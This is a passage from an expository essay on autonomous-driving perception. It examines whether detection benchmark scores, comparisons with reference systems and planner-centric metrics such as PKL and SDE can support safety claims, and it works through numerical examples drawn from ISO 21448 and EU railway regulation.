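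*Conservative Estimation of Perception Relevance of Dynamic Objects for Safe Trajectories* (Mori, Storms and Peters, 2023) separates the question of which objects a system needs to perceive from the question of how well it needs to perceive them. Benchmarks answer the first question implicitly by scoring some objects and leaving out others. KITTI selects objects by their height in the image, nuScenes by a distance limit for each class, and Waymo by the range within which annotators drew boxes. Mori and colleagues call such rules arbitrary and criticize them for not taking safety into account.

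The paper's own answer covers only collisions on motorways. It treats an object as irrelevant if the object cannot restrict the car's safe actions, even under worst-case assumptions about every uncertainty. Calculating this requires the car's reaction time, the braking and acceleration it can guarantee, and the traffic rules it must obey. A set of labelled recordings includes none of this information. The paper leaves open how well the car must perceive the relevant objects.

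The nuScenes organisers added the planning KL divergence (PKL) to their evaluation. According to Hoss and colleagues, PKL measures how much a trained planner's predictions differ when it is given the detector's objects instead of the labelled ones. Ranking the nuScenes entries by PKL instead of mAP would have changed the order significantly. But PKL has no pass mark either, and Mori and colleagues point out that results from a specific planner are valid only for that planner.

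The recordings come from particular places and conditions. Caesar and colleagues note that existing driving datasets concentrate on particular ODDs and that generalisation to new environments needs more research. But the city where data was recorded is not the same as an ODD declared for a product. A benchmark could name a reference vehicle, planner and ODD, and use existing methods to derive a pass mark for that combination. The mark would apply to that vehicle, but most research groups that submit a detector have no particular vehicle in mind.

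### What counts as a pedestrian

A requirement to detect pedestrians needs a definition of "pedestrian". *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) quotes Merriam-Webster's definition, "a person going on foot", and treats an unambiguous definition as an open issue. Among other options, it suggests writing "person" in the specification instead, because that is closer to what the engineers mean.

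In *The EuroCity Persons Dataset* (2018), a collection of street scenes from European cities, annotators labelled wheelchair users as riders and their wheelchairs as vehicles. nuScenes has a separate label for wheelchairs, but according to the supplement by Caesar and colleagues, its detection challenge does not score wheelchairs, strollers or personal mobility devices, so a detector could miss every wheelchair user and still rank first.

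Other rules are just as reasonable and give different results. Waymo's labelling instructions, reproduced in *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* (2025), count people on skateboards, kick scooters and Segways as pedestrians, but people on bicycles as cyclists. *3D Object Detection*, the task description for the Argoverse driving benchmark, counts anyone who is not driving or riding in or on a vehicle as a pedestrian, including people sitting or lying down. Annotators also don't always apply the rules consistently. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025) found that in the older Caltech pedestrian dataset, a person in an enclosed walkway above the road was labelled "person", while someone waiting on the pavement, closer to the car, had a different label.

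These choices can affect road safety. *PCICF* (2025) cites an example from ISO 21448, the standard for hazards that arise without any malfunction, in which a detector may ignore a skateboarder who moves faster than the pedestrians in its training data.

*Ambiguous Annotations* (Schwirten, Scholz and colleagues, 2024) shows why adding labelling rules does not remove all ambiguity. Under a common rule, a person with a bicycle is a pedestrian if at least one foot is on the ground, but in some images a parked car or poor resolution hides the feet. The instructions could cover that case too, but Schwirten and colleagues argue that no finite list of rules covers every case. A longer list also causes new errors because annotators cannot remember it all.

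This is a serious gap for safety engineers. ISO 26262, the main standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars, assumes that engineers specify completely what each component must do and then check the component against that specification. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, argue that nobody can write a complete specification for pedestrian recognition, because people learn such categories partly from examples. Training images cannot replace the specification because they are finite and may be unrepresentative, while a written rule also applies to situations that nobody has recorded.

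Salay and Czarnecki tried to quantify the loss by reviewing the software verification and testing methods that ISO 26262 recommends and judging which still work without a specification. They gave double weight to the highly recommended methods. The result was 50% for verification and 52% for testing. *An Analysis of ISO 26262* (2017), an earlier paper they wrote with Queiroz, recommended that the standard stop requiring a complete specification for perception and ask for partial specifications where engineers can write them.

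Unclear labels also make a fixed threshold unstable. Schwirten and colleagues measured how ambiguous an object is from the answers annotators would give if asked whether it is a human being:

ambiguity = 1 − (1 − u) × 2 × |y − ½|

Here u is the share of annotators who cannot tell, and y is the share of "yes" among the definite answers. If seven out of ten annotators say yes, one says no and two cannot tell, the ambiguity is 1 − 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.40. If five say yes, two say no and three cannot tell, it is 0.70. EuroCity Persons publishes only the final labels, so the team used a model to estimate the annotators' answers.

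They then removed the most ambiguous people from the test images, and every accuracy measure improved for both of the detectors they tested. The removed people were disproportionately those partly hidden behind something, who are harder to see but no less vulnerable. A detector could therefore go from failing a fixed threshold to passing it because someone cleaned up the labels, even though the detector itself had not changed. The comparison between the two detectors was more stable, since the one trained without ambiguous examples had the higher precision whether or not the test images included them.

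This is a good argument for comparing detectors on the same labels, but a weaker one against pass marks. Hoss and colleagues relay a distinction between specifying a concept (what a pedestrian is) and specifying performance (how far away, how reliably and how quickly the system must detect one). Developers can still set a performance figure when the concept is ambiguous, as the SMIRK team did for its almost empty country road. But the ambiguity limits what the figure means, because a miss rate of 7% is measured only on the people whom the annotators labelled as pedestrians.

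### Scores that keep rising

Researchers have to show that a new method improves on older ones, and a ranking lets them do so at any level of accuracy. A fixed pass mark is less useful for this. If the nuScenes team had required an NDS of 50% in 2019, both of its baseline detectors would have failed, and the best entry in that year's challenge would have passed by 13 points. Later entrants could have shown only that they passed too. On KITTI-360, all three of the detectors mentioned earlier would have failed a mark of 10 for three-dimensional boxes, although one was measurably better than the others.

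A ranking also makes results comparable across research groups that use different hardware, training methods and sensors. A reader can quickly see whether an unfamiliar detector beats a familiar one. Reviewers and readers want to know this, which may be one reason leaderboards remain popular.

The need to rank systems has influenced the metrics. Hoss and colleagues explain that tracking metrics often condense many aspects of performance into a few numbers because their purpose is comparison. One of the metrics they describe, Higher-Order Tracking Accuracy, balances its component measures so that none dominates, which makes comparisons between trackers fair. A safety engineer may instead want a metric in which missing one pedestrian in the car's path outweighs tracking a hundred parked cars well.

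Rankings lose information too, once the leading entries are so close that a few doubtful labels decide the order. *Guideline-Consistent Segmentation via Multi-Agent Refinement* illustrates how much checking labels can need. To evaluate a method for following Waymo's labelling instructions, it uses 101 images selected by hand for labels that strictly follow those instructions, because noisy labels could make the results misleading.

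Research incentives don't rule out a pass mark either. MLPerf Automotive sets a minimum accuracy and compares the speed of the submissions that reach it. Designers of detection benchmarks could similarly set a minimum score and still rank every entry. They would have to justify the minimum they chose, and wanting to compare methods is not a reason to choose one minimum over another.

### Acceptance criteria in industry

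*In the Driver's Seat* (Song, Gao and colleagues, 2026) offers some recent evidence that carmakers have not agreed on how good automated driving systems as a whole must be. If they had agreed on a figure for perception, benchmark designers could adopt it.

The team interviewed nine practitioners from nine companies in Sweden, China, Germany, the United Kingdom, Japan and Belgium. Six of the companies had more than 10,000 employees, and one had ten or fewer. The interviewees included testers, engineers, a researcher and managers, and had two to twelve years of experience in automated driving. Each interview lasted 45 to 75 minutes and followed nine guiding questions, one of which asked for the goals and acceptance criteria of each testing activity. The team coded the transcripts without predefined themes, grouped the codes into themes, and let the interviewees correct their transcripts.

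The companies do use thresholds. Interviewees mentioned requirements set before a test campaign, minimum success rates and accuracy, scenario coverage, and mileage targets for each stage of a release. Two said they relied partly on engineering experience when it was unclear whether they had tested enough. Two others said that time and resources also affect how much they test. Song and colleagues conclude that no single criterion decides when testing is sufficient.

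According to their seventh key finding, the most fundamental problem is determining whether the evidence is sufficient for a convincing safety or release decision, and common acceptance criteria and comparable benchmarks remain limited. An analyst at a Swedish vehicle manufacturer reported writing structured safety arguments but still struggling to settle what "safe enough" means at the top of the argument. The managing director of a small Japanese company said that developers rarely publish comparable results, sensor configurations or evaluation procedures. Interviewees proposed common standards and benchmarks with industry support, but reported no generally effective solution for acceptance criteria.

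The study has limits, most of which Song and colleagues acknowledge. The team already knew seven of the nine interviewees or had met them through earlier collaborations, and it relied on interviewees' descriptions of their companies' tests without inspecting the tests. The questions also concerned whole driving systems, so the answers do not show whether individual companies have strict internal pass marks for perception, though some may well have them. The interviews do support the conclusion that benchmark designers have no shared, public pass mark to adopt.

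### Good research practice and safety

Two of these explanations are enough to justify relative judging in research. The designers wanted to compare methods, and a comparison on common data remains informative while scores rise and labels stay imperfect. A pass mark would add little to that work. The designers also had no vehicle, planner or ODD to work from, so any safety threshold they set would have been a guess. The lack of an industry standard explains why they set no pass marks but does not justify it, because researchers could help develop a standard.

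Most benchmark designers never claimed to certify safety, so it would be unfair to fault them for leaving out a safety threshold. But anyone who uses a score from a research paper to argue that a car is safe still needs one. A detector that leads Waymo's leaderboard agreed with Waymo's labels better than its competitors did, by Waymo's metric, but it could still miss too many pedestrians for a car at 50 km/h.

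Adding a pass mark to a benchmark would not by itself make it a test of safety. Hoss and colleagues report that it is possible to write complete pass-or-fail criteria for metrics that ignore safety, such as average precision, but these criteria would describe the general quality of the detector. Safety assurance also needs requirements for what perception must do so that the vehicle avoids harm, and their review describes setting these requirements as an open problem.

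## When being better than a reference supports a safety claim

### What rank leaves out

*Checklist to Transparently Define Test Oracles for TP, FP, and FN Objects* (2023) describes driving leaderboards as rankings by similarity to hidden reference labels. A rank depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay the same even when the number of errors changes greatly.

Suppose three detectors miss 1, 2 and 4 of every 100,000 pedestrians who step into the car's path. If all three miss rates were 1,000 times as high, the detectors would miss 1, 2 and 4 of every 100, and their ranking would be the same. For a car that meets 50 such pedestrians a day, the best detector would miss one about every five and a half years at the lower rate and one every two days at the higher rate.

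Comparing errors with a baseline's errors, as Robo3D does, doesn't distinguish miss rates of 0.001% and 0.002% from miss rates of 1% and 2%, because the best detector makes half as many misses as the next one in both cases. The lead in percentage points does change, from 0.001 to 1, but a one-point lead could equally separate miss rates of 41% and 42%.

Aviation authorities avoid this problem by setting limits that do not depend on how other aircraft perform. Pai (2025) explains in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that they limit the average probability of a harmful event, with lower limits for more severe effects. For minor effects, such as a slight increase in the crew's workload, the limit is 10⁻³ per flight hour. A system that fails once in 100,000 hours meets this limit. If its failure rate rose by a factor of 1,000, it would fail once in 100 hours, ten times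 as often as the limit allows.

### The comparative safety argument

A comparison can still support a safety claim if there are separate grounds for accepting the reference. The argument has four premises:

1. The people responsible for safety already accept the reference system's risk.
2. The new system will operate under the same conditions as the reference.
3. The quantity compared tracks harm, so a system that does better on it does not cause more harm.
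4. The new system's lead is larger than sampling error could explain.

If all four hold, the new system is acceptably safe. Writing R for the rate of harm and C for the conditions of use, we can express the argument as

R(new system, C) ≤ R(reference, C) ≤ highest acceptable R.

The test result supports the left-hand inequality, provided the score tracks harm and the lead is not due to chance. The reference's acceptance supports the right-hand one. C must be the same throughout, because a reference that is safe on motorways may not be safe in a town.

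Even a large lead over a reference does not support a safety claim if one of the claim's premises is missing. The premise that a better score means less harm is especially easy to take for granted. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and warn that halving a model's toxicity score does not necessarily halve the harm it causes. Liao, Cheng and colleagues report in *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) that, in driving simulations, mAP follows the collision rate less closely than a metric designed for safety does.

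### The principles in ISO 21448

Safety engineers have long used comparative arguments. ISO 21448 requires developers to show that the risk remaining after all safety measures meets acceptance criteria. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) notes that these criteria apply to the whole vehicle, and that engineers can use them to derive performance targets for its parts, such as a limit on ghost detections.

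*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists four principles that the standard offers as a basis for such criteria. Developers may also use others.

| Principle | What it requires | What developers compare the risk with |
|---|---|---|
| GAMAB (French for "globally at least as good") | The new system is at least as safe overall as an existing one | A comparable, established system |
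| Positive risk balance | The system prevents more harm than it causes | Usually human driving, or the accidents that the system is meant to prevent |
| Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM) | The system adds very little to the risk of death that people already face | The natural death rate in the age group where it is lowest |
| ALARP ("as low as reasonably practicable") | Developers reduce the risk until further measures would be out of proportion to their benefit | The cost and effect of further measures |

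Betschinske and colleagues observe that all four need a "benchmark", meaning an event or quantity to compare the risk with, rather than a set of labelled recordings. All four are comparative in this broad sense, but only GAMAB and positive risk balance compare the system with another way of doing the same job, as the four-premise argument does. MEM works more like a fixed limit, since natural death rates do not change when a competitor releases a better car.

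ALARP compares a system with safer versions of itself. A team could take every affordable measure and still have a detector that misses one pedestrian in ten, so ALARP also needs an upper limit above which no risk is tolerable, however expensive it is to reduce.

Betschinske and colleagues illustrate such a comparison with an example from the standard's annexes. An automatic emergency-braking system may brake for a ghost, and the car behind may then run into it. In the example, the risk is acceptable if unintended braking is no more likely than a rear-end collision caused by a human driver. The average distance between such collisions is

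B = M / A,

where M is the distance that all vehicles travel in a year and A is the number of rear-end collisions in that year. With invented figures of 600 billion km and 200,000 collisions, B is 3 million km, so the system may brake without reason at most once in 3 million km. The annex recommends the highest plausible value for M and the lowest for A, which gives the strictest limit. Developers can also add a safety factor.

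The example compares a needless braking with a collision. Many needless brakings do no harm, so the comparison exaggerates the risk from the system, which makes a pass more convincing. But Betschinske and colleagues also point out that the limit is too generous because it assumes emergency braking can prevent every rear-end collision. If it could prevent only half, a positive balance would require at least 6 million km between needless brakings.

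### What European railway rules require of a reference

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) sets out how railway companies and manufacturers must assess the risk of a significant change to the railway. They can show that a hazard is under control by following a recognised code of practice, comparing the system with a reference system, or estimating the risk explicitly. An independent body then assesses their work.

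The Commission defines a reference system as one "proven in use to have an acceptable safety level". In the consolidated text of August 2015, a reference has to meet these conditions:

- Its use has shown that it is acceptably safe, and it would still qualify for approval in the country where the change is planned.
- It has similar functions and interfaces to the new system.
- Its operating conditions are similar.
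- Its environmental conditions are similar.

The reference must still qualify for approval, which excludes old equipment that authorities tolerate only because it is already in service. For example, a company cannot justify a new signalling system by comparing it with one from 1960 if no authority would approve the 1960 design today.

If a reference meets all four conditions, the risks from the hazards it covers count as acceptable. Engineers may take the safety requirements for the new system from the reference's safety analyses or safety records. If the new system deviates from the reference, they have to show that it is at least as safe, using a second reference, a code of practice or an explicit estimate. If they can't, they have to add safety measures for the deviations. They must also use one of the other methods to assess any hazards that the reference does not cover.

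These rules have no legal force for cars, but they closely match the comparative argument. Proof in use and continued eligibility for approval correspond to the premise that the reference's risk is acceptable, and the three similarity requirements to the premise of equal conditions. The Commission also has engineers compare hazards and levels of safety directly. A detection score is a less direct measure of harm, so someone who compares detectors has to show separately how the score relates to harm.

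Assessing each hazard separately also prevents an improvement in one area from hiding a new danger in another. If a braking system misses fewer pedestrians than its reference but brakes more often for objects that aren't there, the unnecessary braking still needs a separate safety argument.

### A published baseline

The first premise does not hold for PointPillars, one of the nuScenes baselines. When Caesar and colleagues published its score, they did not propose a driverless car that relied on PointPillars, and no authority had accepted the risk of such a car.

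Some of the other premises may hold, since all entrants use the same recordings and labels, and a large lead on thousands of objects may well not be due to chance. This supports the claim that the new detector is better than PointPillars on nuScenes, but not that it is safe enough, because there is no accepted level of risk for it to match. If a baseline misses 30% of the pedestrians in the car's path and a new detector misses 15%, a car that uses the new detector and meets 50 such pedestrians a day would still miss seven or eight of them.

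Use in hundreds of research papers does not give a baseline a record of safe driving. Even if a carmaker put the baseline into a product, any risk accepted would be that of the whole product, not of the baseline alone. The same detector might be acceptable in a system that warns an attentive driver but unacceptable in a driverless car.

### An update to a deployed detector

Suppose a company has operated driverless cars in one city for several years, and the licensing authority accepts their rate of harm. The company now wants to replace only the detector. The reference is the existing vehicle with its old detector, and the argument that the new version is safe enough because it is better than this reference has a good chance of working.

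Unlike the designers of a public benchmark, the company has a particular vehicle and ODD. The old detector has already operated with the same brakes and planner, on the same streets, at an accepted level of risk, so the company does not need to work out a tolerable error rate from scratch. If the new detector makes no more dangerous errors than the old one, the vehicle should be no more dangerous. The company still needs enough driving experience to show that the old system's risk was acceptable.

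The test must also reflect the conditions in which the cars drive. The following invented miss rates show how an average can mislead.

| Share of pedestrians missed | Old detector | New detector |
|---|---|---|
| By day | 2% | 1% |
| At night | 6% | 9% |
| Test set with 90% of pedestrians by day | 2.4% | 1.8% |
| Fleet that meets half its pedestrians at night | 4.0% | 5.0% |

The new detector misses a quarter fewer pedestrians than the old one on the test set, but it would miss a quarter more on the road. According to *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, an analysis under ISO 21448 has to establish the conditions under which a system meets a performance target. If the company compared the detectors separately by day and at night, it would find the problem before releasing the update.

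A detector that is more accurate in all conditions can also make the car less safe because of how it interacts with the planner. Suppose the old detector places pedestrians 0.3 m closer to the car than they really are, and the planner keeps 1 m away from the reported position. The car actually passes 1.3 m away from them. An update that removes the error improves the detector's score, but the car now passes 0.3 m closer to people. The company's record of safe driving came partly from the old detector's error, so engineers have to test the new detector together with the planner.

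The argument also weakens if the company takes the updated cars to another city. The old detector has no record there, and the new city may have trams, steeper hills or more snow. Similarly, the Commission's railway rules require other assessors to recognise an earlier safety assessment only if the system will be used under the same functional, operational and environmental conditions and the earlier assessment applied equivalent criteria for acceptable risk.

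### Human drivers

Many new driving functions have no automated predecessor with an accepted record, so developers often use human drivers as the reference. An industry paper published by BMW Group collects design and testing methods meant to maximise the evidence for a positive risk balance compared with average human driving.

The average hides large differences between drivers. In *The Operational Domain and the Human Driver as the Baseline*, a company talk at a workshop of the US standards institute NIST, Agnew (2023) asked whether a 47-year-old travelling from Michigan to Florida would be happy to let an 18-year-old drive. His chart of fatality rates by age marked a difference of 680%, or 7.8 times as many deaths. A system that halved the higher rate would still cause 3.9 times as many deaths as the safer group. Agnew also stressed that conditions matter when comparing automated vehicles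 with people. If the automated car drives only in clear weather, its crash rate should be compared with people's crash rate in clear weather.

It is also debatable whether human driving meets the first premise. Societies allow people to drive despite the deaths, but that does not prove they would accept as many deaths from machines. A developer who relies on this comparison should justify assuming they would, or aim for a lower death rate than that of human drivers.

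Even a good comparison with human crash rates supports a claim about the vehicle rather than its detector. Human drivers do not output bounding boxes, so a detector's average precision cannot be compared with theirs. People also crash for reasons other than poor perception, such as speeding or falling asleep. An automated car does not fall asleep, so it could crash less often than people do even if it is worse at recognising pedestrians.

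### Human vision

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) compares machines directly with human vision. It starts from the idea that if a change to an image does not affect a person's answer, it should not affect a machine's. For example, if frost on a camera lens is light enough that people can still recognise a car easily, a vision system should recognise the car as reliably as it would without the frost.

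The team first needed a common scale for different kinds of change. They used VIF, an existing measure of how much visual information a changed image keeps. For visible changes that make the image worse, they define

visual change = 1 − VIF.

Changes that people cannot see, or that improve the image, count as 0. This scale makes amounts of frost and blur comparable, even though the software that produces them has different settings for each.

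The team used a checklist of hazards for computer vision to choose eight relevant image changes: frost, brightness, contrast, blur, noise, compression and two kinds of colour change. In an online experiment, about 2,000 people viewed pictures for 200 milliseconds each and decided whether each one showed a car. No participant saw more than one version of the same picture. For photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, the team collected 40,000 answers for changed pictures and 40,000 for originals.

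The researchers sorted the picture pairs by visual change and looked for the point at which people's performance dropped significantly. For frost, the limit was 0.84 for accuracy and 0.91 for giving the same answer as before. Up to the accuracy limit, a machine must be at least as accurate on the changed pictures as on the originals. Up to the consistency limit, it must also keep its answers, right or wrong, at least as consistently as it does when the change is tiny. Engineers can check consistency on unlabelled recordings.

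Hu and colleagues tested 13 image-recognition models, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. In one of the clear failures, the accuracy of a model called RLAT on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small pictures, fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed within the range that people tolerate.

Other failures are less informative. ResNet50, a widely used model, recognised 99.53% of clean photographs correctly and 99.08% of those with added noise, a difference of 0.45 percentage points with a standard deviation of 0.61. A model passes only if this difference plus 1.645 standard deviations is zero or less, and for ResNet50 the sum is about 1.45 points. With the same uncertainty, it could pass only by scoring about one point higher on noisy photographs than on clean ones, which would put its accuracy above 100%. Its failure therefore leaves its robustness unproven, but does not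 show that noise seriously harms it. Several models came close to meeting the consistency requirement.

These requirements also set no minimum accuracy on the original images. They use human performance to determine how much an image may change, but they compare the machine's accuracy on changed images with its own accuracy on the originals. Hu and colleagues give an example in which ResNet50 recognises one of three original pictures and two of six versions with altered brightness. Its accuracy is 33% in both cases, so it meets the accuracy requirement. A model can thus satisfy the rule "if a human can see it, so should your system" while failing to recognise most of what a human can see. Preventing this would require a separate minimum for accuracy on the original images.

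Other gaps also separate this experiment from a claim about safe driving. Drivers normally have a continuous view of the road and can look again if unsure, whereas participants saw a still picture for a fifth of a second. They only had to say whether a car was present, not where it was or how fast it was moving. Hu and colleagues note that the limits apply only to images similar to those in the experiment, and their data support this. For frost, the accuracy limit was 0.84 for ImageNet photographs but 0.61 for the small CIFAR-10 pictures. The researchers leave object detection, and the use of their requirements as evidence in safety cases, to future work.

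Mori and colleagues have also worked on how well a car must perceive the objects that matter to its safety. *Defining Object Detection Requirements for Safe Automated Driving* (Mori, 2024) is a doctoral dissertation on such requirements. Liao and colleagues report adapting detection tests to safety and exploring pass-or-fail criteria inspired by human perception.

A criterion based on human drivers could set the missing level of accuracy. Engineers could measure the distance at which attentive drivers notice a pedestrian at night and require the detector to report her from at least that far away. If drivers noticed her at 45 m, every detector would have to report her at 45 m or farther, regardless of its performance on other images. Developers would still have to show that drivers who notice pedestrians at that distance have an acceptable crash risk, and that the vehicle can stop as quickly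 as theirs.

### Permitted losses

Developers often allow a new version to be slightly worse than the reference, for instance because it runs faster. MLPerf Automotive's accuracy targets allow this. But GAMAB and the railway rules require a system to be at least as safe as its reference, so any permitted loss of safety needs separate justification.

Small losses can accumulate when each version becomes the reference for the next. Suppose a deployed detector finds 95% of pedestrians, and an update passes if its recall is no more than 0.5 percentage points below the previous version's. After ten updates, recall could fall to 90%. The share of missed pedestrians would then have doubled from 5% to 10%, although every update passed.

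A percentage rule can drift further. If each update has to retain only 99% of its predecessor's recall, ten updates can reduce the recall to

0.95 × 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.859,

so the detector may miss 14.1% of pedestrians. A company can prevent this by comparing every update with the original accepted version as well as with the latest one. The Commission addresses a similar problem in its railway rules. When companies decide whether a change is significant, they have to consider it together with all recent safety-related changes that they judged too small to be significant.

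Even one update can lose more than the percentage suggests. The next table, also illustrative arithmetic, applies a "99% of the reference" rule to recall.

| Reference recall | Lowest recall that passes | Misses by the reference | Misses allowed | Allowed misses as a multiple of the reference's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.891 | 10% | 10.9% | 1.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.9801 | 1% | 1.99% | 1.99 |
| 0.999 | 0.98901 | 0.1% | 1.099% | 10.99 |

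The rule allows the new detector to miss 1% of the pedestrians that the reference found. This adds little when the reference misses 10% of all pedestrians, but when it misses only 0.1%, the number of misses can become about eleven times as high. As the reference gets better, the rule therefore allows a larger relative increase in misses that could cause harm.

Developers can avoid this by limiting the increase in misses instead. If a new detector may have at most 5% more misses than the reference, the permitted miss rate is 10.5% for a reference that misses 10%, and 1.05% for one that misses 1%. Whether a 5% increase is acceptable still depends on how far the reference's risk is below the highest acceptable risk. No increase is acceptable if the reference is at that limit, but if it is at a tenth of the limit, even twice as much harm would be tolerable. Developers therefore need an absolute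 limit on harm to justify a tolerance, even if they state the criterion relative to a baseline.

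## Average accuracy and the errors that cause collisions

Passing even a fixed threshold, such as an mAP of at least 0.60, would be weak evidence of safety, because average precision does not weight errors by their consequences. Philion, Kar and Fidler (2020) point out in *Learning to Evaluate Perception Models Using Planner-Centric Metrics* that missing a parked car far away counts as much as missing a car that brakes hard just ahead.

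Averaging over classes changes this only a little. If the recordings contain fewer pedestrians than cars, each missed pedestrian lowers mAP more than each missed car does. But a pedestrian on a distant pavement still counts as much as one in the vehicle's path.

### Equal recall, different misses

Suppose the test recordings contain 20 pedestrians, 4 of them on a crossing 10 m ahead of the car and 16 on a pavement 40 m away. Two detectors each find 18 of the 20 pedestrians.

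| | Missed on the crossing | Missed on the pavement | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 0 of 4 | 2 of 16 | 0.90 |
| Detector B | 2 of 4 | 0 of 16 | 0.90 |

If the two detectors' correct and false boxes also fall in the same order when sorted by confidence, the detectors have the same AP. They then both pass or both fail any AP threshold, even though B misses half the people on the crossing.

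Real detectors make many errors of the harmless kind. Kaul, Bultmann and colleagues (2026), in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, estimated how hard a car would have to brake because of each error. For an object straight ahead that keeps a constant speed, the required deceleration is

a = Δv² / (2 × (R − Δv × t)),

where Δv is the speed at which the car closes in on the object, R is the distance between them, and t is the reaction time, which the team set at 0.3 seconds. A car that travels at 50 km/h and registers a standing pedestrian at 40 m has to brake at 2.7 m/s². If it registers her only at 15 m, it needs 8.9 m/s², which is close to a full emergency stop. For a missed object, Kaul and colleagues take the highest value that occurs while the miss lasts. For a ghost, they multiply the average braking by the duration, so a ghost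 that persists for many seconds counts for more than one that flickers.

On nuScenes and Argoverse 2, between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below the thresholds Kaul and colleagues chose for a critical error. Most of the errors that lower a detector's score may therefore have little to do with collisions. The share depends on those thresholds, and Kaul and colleagues warn that their measures do not replace closed-loop tests, in which a complete system drives and its decisions affect what happens next.

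### Comparing the planner's decisions

One way to find the errors that matter is to check which of them change the car's path. Philion and colleagues did this with planning KL-divergence (PKL), the measure that the nuScenes organisers later added to their evaluation. It takes four steps:

1. Train a planner to predict where a human-driven car will go, using the labelled objects and a map. The planner divides the area around the car into squares of 0.3 m and outputs the probability that the car will be in each square, at quarter-second steps over roughly the next four seconds.
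2. Run the planner on a scene with the labelled objects. Call the resulting probabilities p.
3. Run it again with the detector's objects. Call these probabilities q.
4. Add up p × ln(p / q) over all squares and time steps.

A perfect detector scores 0, and higher values are worse. To see how the formula separates errors, reduce the planner's output to two possibilities, stopping before a crossing and driving on. With the labelled objects, it gives a probability of 90% to stopping. If the detector misses the pedestrian and this falls to 10%, the divergence is

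0.9 × ln(0.9 / 0.1) + 0.1 × ln(0.1 / 0.9) ≈ 1.76.

If the detector misses a parked car instead, and the probability of stopping moves only from 90% to 88%, the divergence is about 0.002.

Philion and colleagues removed five cars at a time from nuScenes scenes and compared the effect on PKL and on the nuScenes Detection Score (NDS). NDS stayed about the same whichever cars they removed, while PKL rose when the missing cars were near or fast. They also showed people pairs of short clips whose errors the two metrics ranked in opposite order of danger. In 79% of 730 responses, people agreed with the PKL ranking.

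That survey measured opinions rather than collisions, and the participants' comments suggest that some misunderstood the task. The planner is also imprecise. The square it assigned the highest probability was correct in only 19% of cases and was, on average, 1.27 m from the car's true position.

Guo, Caesar and colleagues (2020), in *The efficacy of Neural Planning Metrics*, used PKL to rescore every submission to the nuScenes detection challenge. The rank correlation with mAP was 0.93, where 1 means identical rankings. Among detectors with an mAP above 0.45, however, it was only 0.47, so ranking by PKL would have changed the order at the top considerably. Part of that drop is to be expected, because two metrics usually correlate more strongly across a range that includes very poor detectors (two submissions had an mAP of 0) than within a group of good ones.

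A low PKL can also come from an easy road. The results for three detectors at night show this.

| Detector | mAP, all scenes | mAP, night | PKL, all scenes | PKL, night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noah | 0.65 | 0.39 | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Megvii | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| MonoDIS | 0.30 | 0.08 | 1.79 | 1.22 |

All three detectors were much less accurate at night, yet their PKL improved. Guo and colleagues suggest that planning was simpler because there were fewer objects at night, especially pedestrians. If PKL measured how safely a detector perceives, MonoDIS would be safer at night, even though its mAP falls to 0.08.

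PKL also depends on which boxes the planner receives. When Guo and colleagues accepted car boxes with a confidence above 0.2, Megvii's detector had the better PKL, at 0.85 against 0.93 for Noah. With a threshold of 0.4, Noah had the better PKL, at 0.66 against 0.80 for Megvii. This dependence is realistic because a carmaker also has to choose a confidence threshold, but it means that a PKL ranking holds only for a particular planner and particular settings.

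### Measuring the distance to an object's edge

Deng, Qi and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective*, wanted a metric that does not change with the planner. The team, from Waymo and Google, used geometry instead. They measure two distances to the nearest edge of an object: how far it lies to the side of the line along which the car is heading, and how far ahead it lies. They do this once for the object's true shape and once for the detector's box. The support distance error (SDE) is the larger of the two differences:

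SDE = max(|error to the side|, |error ahead|).

Suppose a pedestrian's nearest edge is 1.2 m to the side and 12 m ahead, and the detector's box begins 1.5 m to the side and 12.1 m ahead. The errors are 0.3 m and 0.1 m, and the SDE is the larger of the two, 0.3 m. To get an object's true shape, Deng and colleagues combined its lidar points from all the frames in which it appeared. Because the SDE is measured against this shape, a box can match the labelled box almost perfectly and still have a large SDE, for instance where its square corner sticks out beyond the rounded corner of a real car.

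Deng and colleagues tested whether SDE relates to collisions better than overlap (IoU) does. They scaled up the outline of the recording car in the Waymo data by 80% and counted a "collision" whenever an object came within it, so these were close approaches in ordinary driving rather than crashes. They then compared the collisions found using objects' true shapes with those found using boxes from the detector PV-RCNN. The boxes had a mean IoU of 0.903 where the two agreed and 0.904 where they disagreed, so IoU did not distinguish the boxes that would mislead a collision check. The mean SDE did differ, at 11 cm where they agreed and 16 cm where they disagreed.

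The team then built SDE into average precision. A box matches an object if its SDE is below 20 cm, and each object counts in proportion to 1/d³, where d is its distance from the car. Under this weighting, a pedestrian at 10 m counts 64 times as much as one at 40 m. For the two detectors with equal recall, the weighted values are

A: (4 × 64 + 14) / (4 × 64 + 16) = 270 / 272 ≈ 0.99,

B: (2 × 64 + 16) / (4 × 64 + 16) = 144 / 272 ≈ 0.53.

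On the Waymo data, ranking four detectors by the distance-weighted score instead of ordinary AP swapped the bottom two and left the top two in place. PointPillars, a light and simple model, had a lower AP than PV-RCNN (0.720 against 0.797) but a slightly higher weighted score (0.817 against 0.808).

Weighting by distance reflects danger imperfectly, because a pedestrian 10 m behind the car gets the same weight as one 10 m ahead. SDE also ignores the sign of the error, so a box 0.3 m too close to the car scores the same as one 0.3 m too far away.

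### Objects reported too far away

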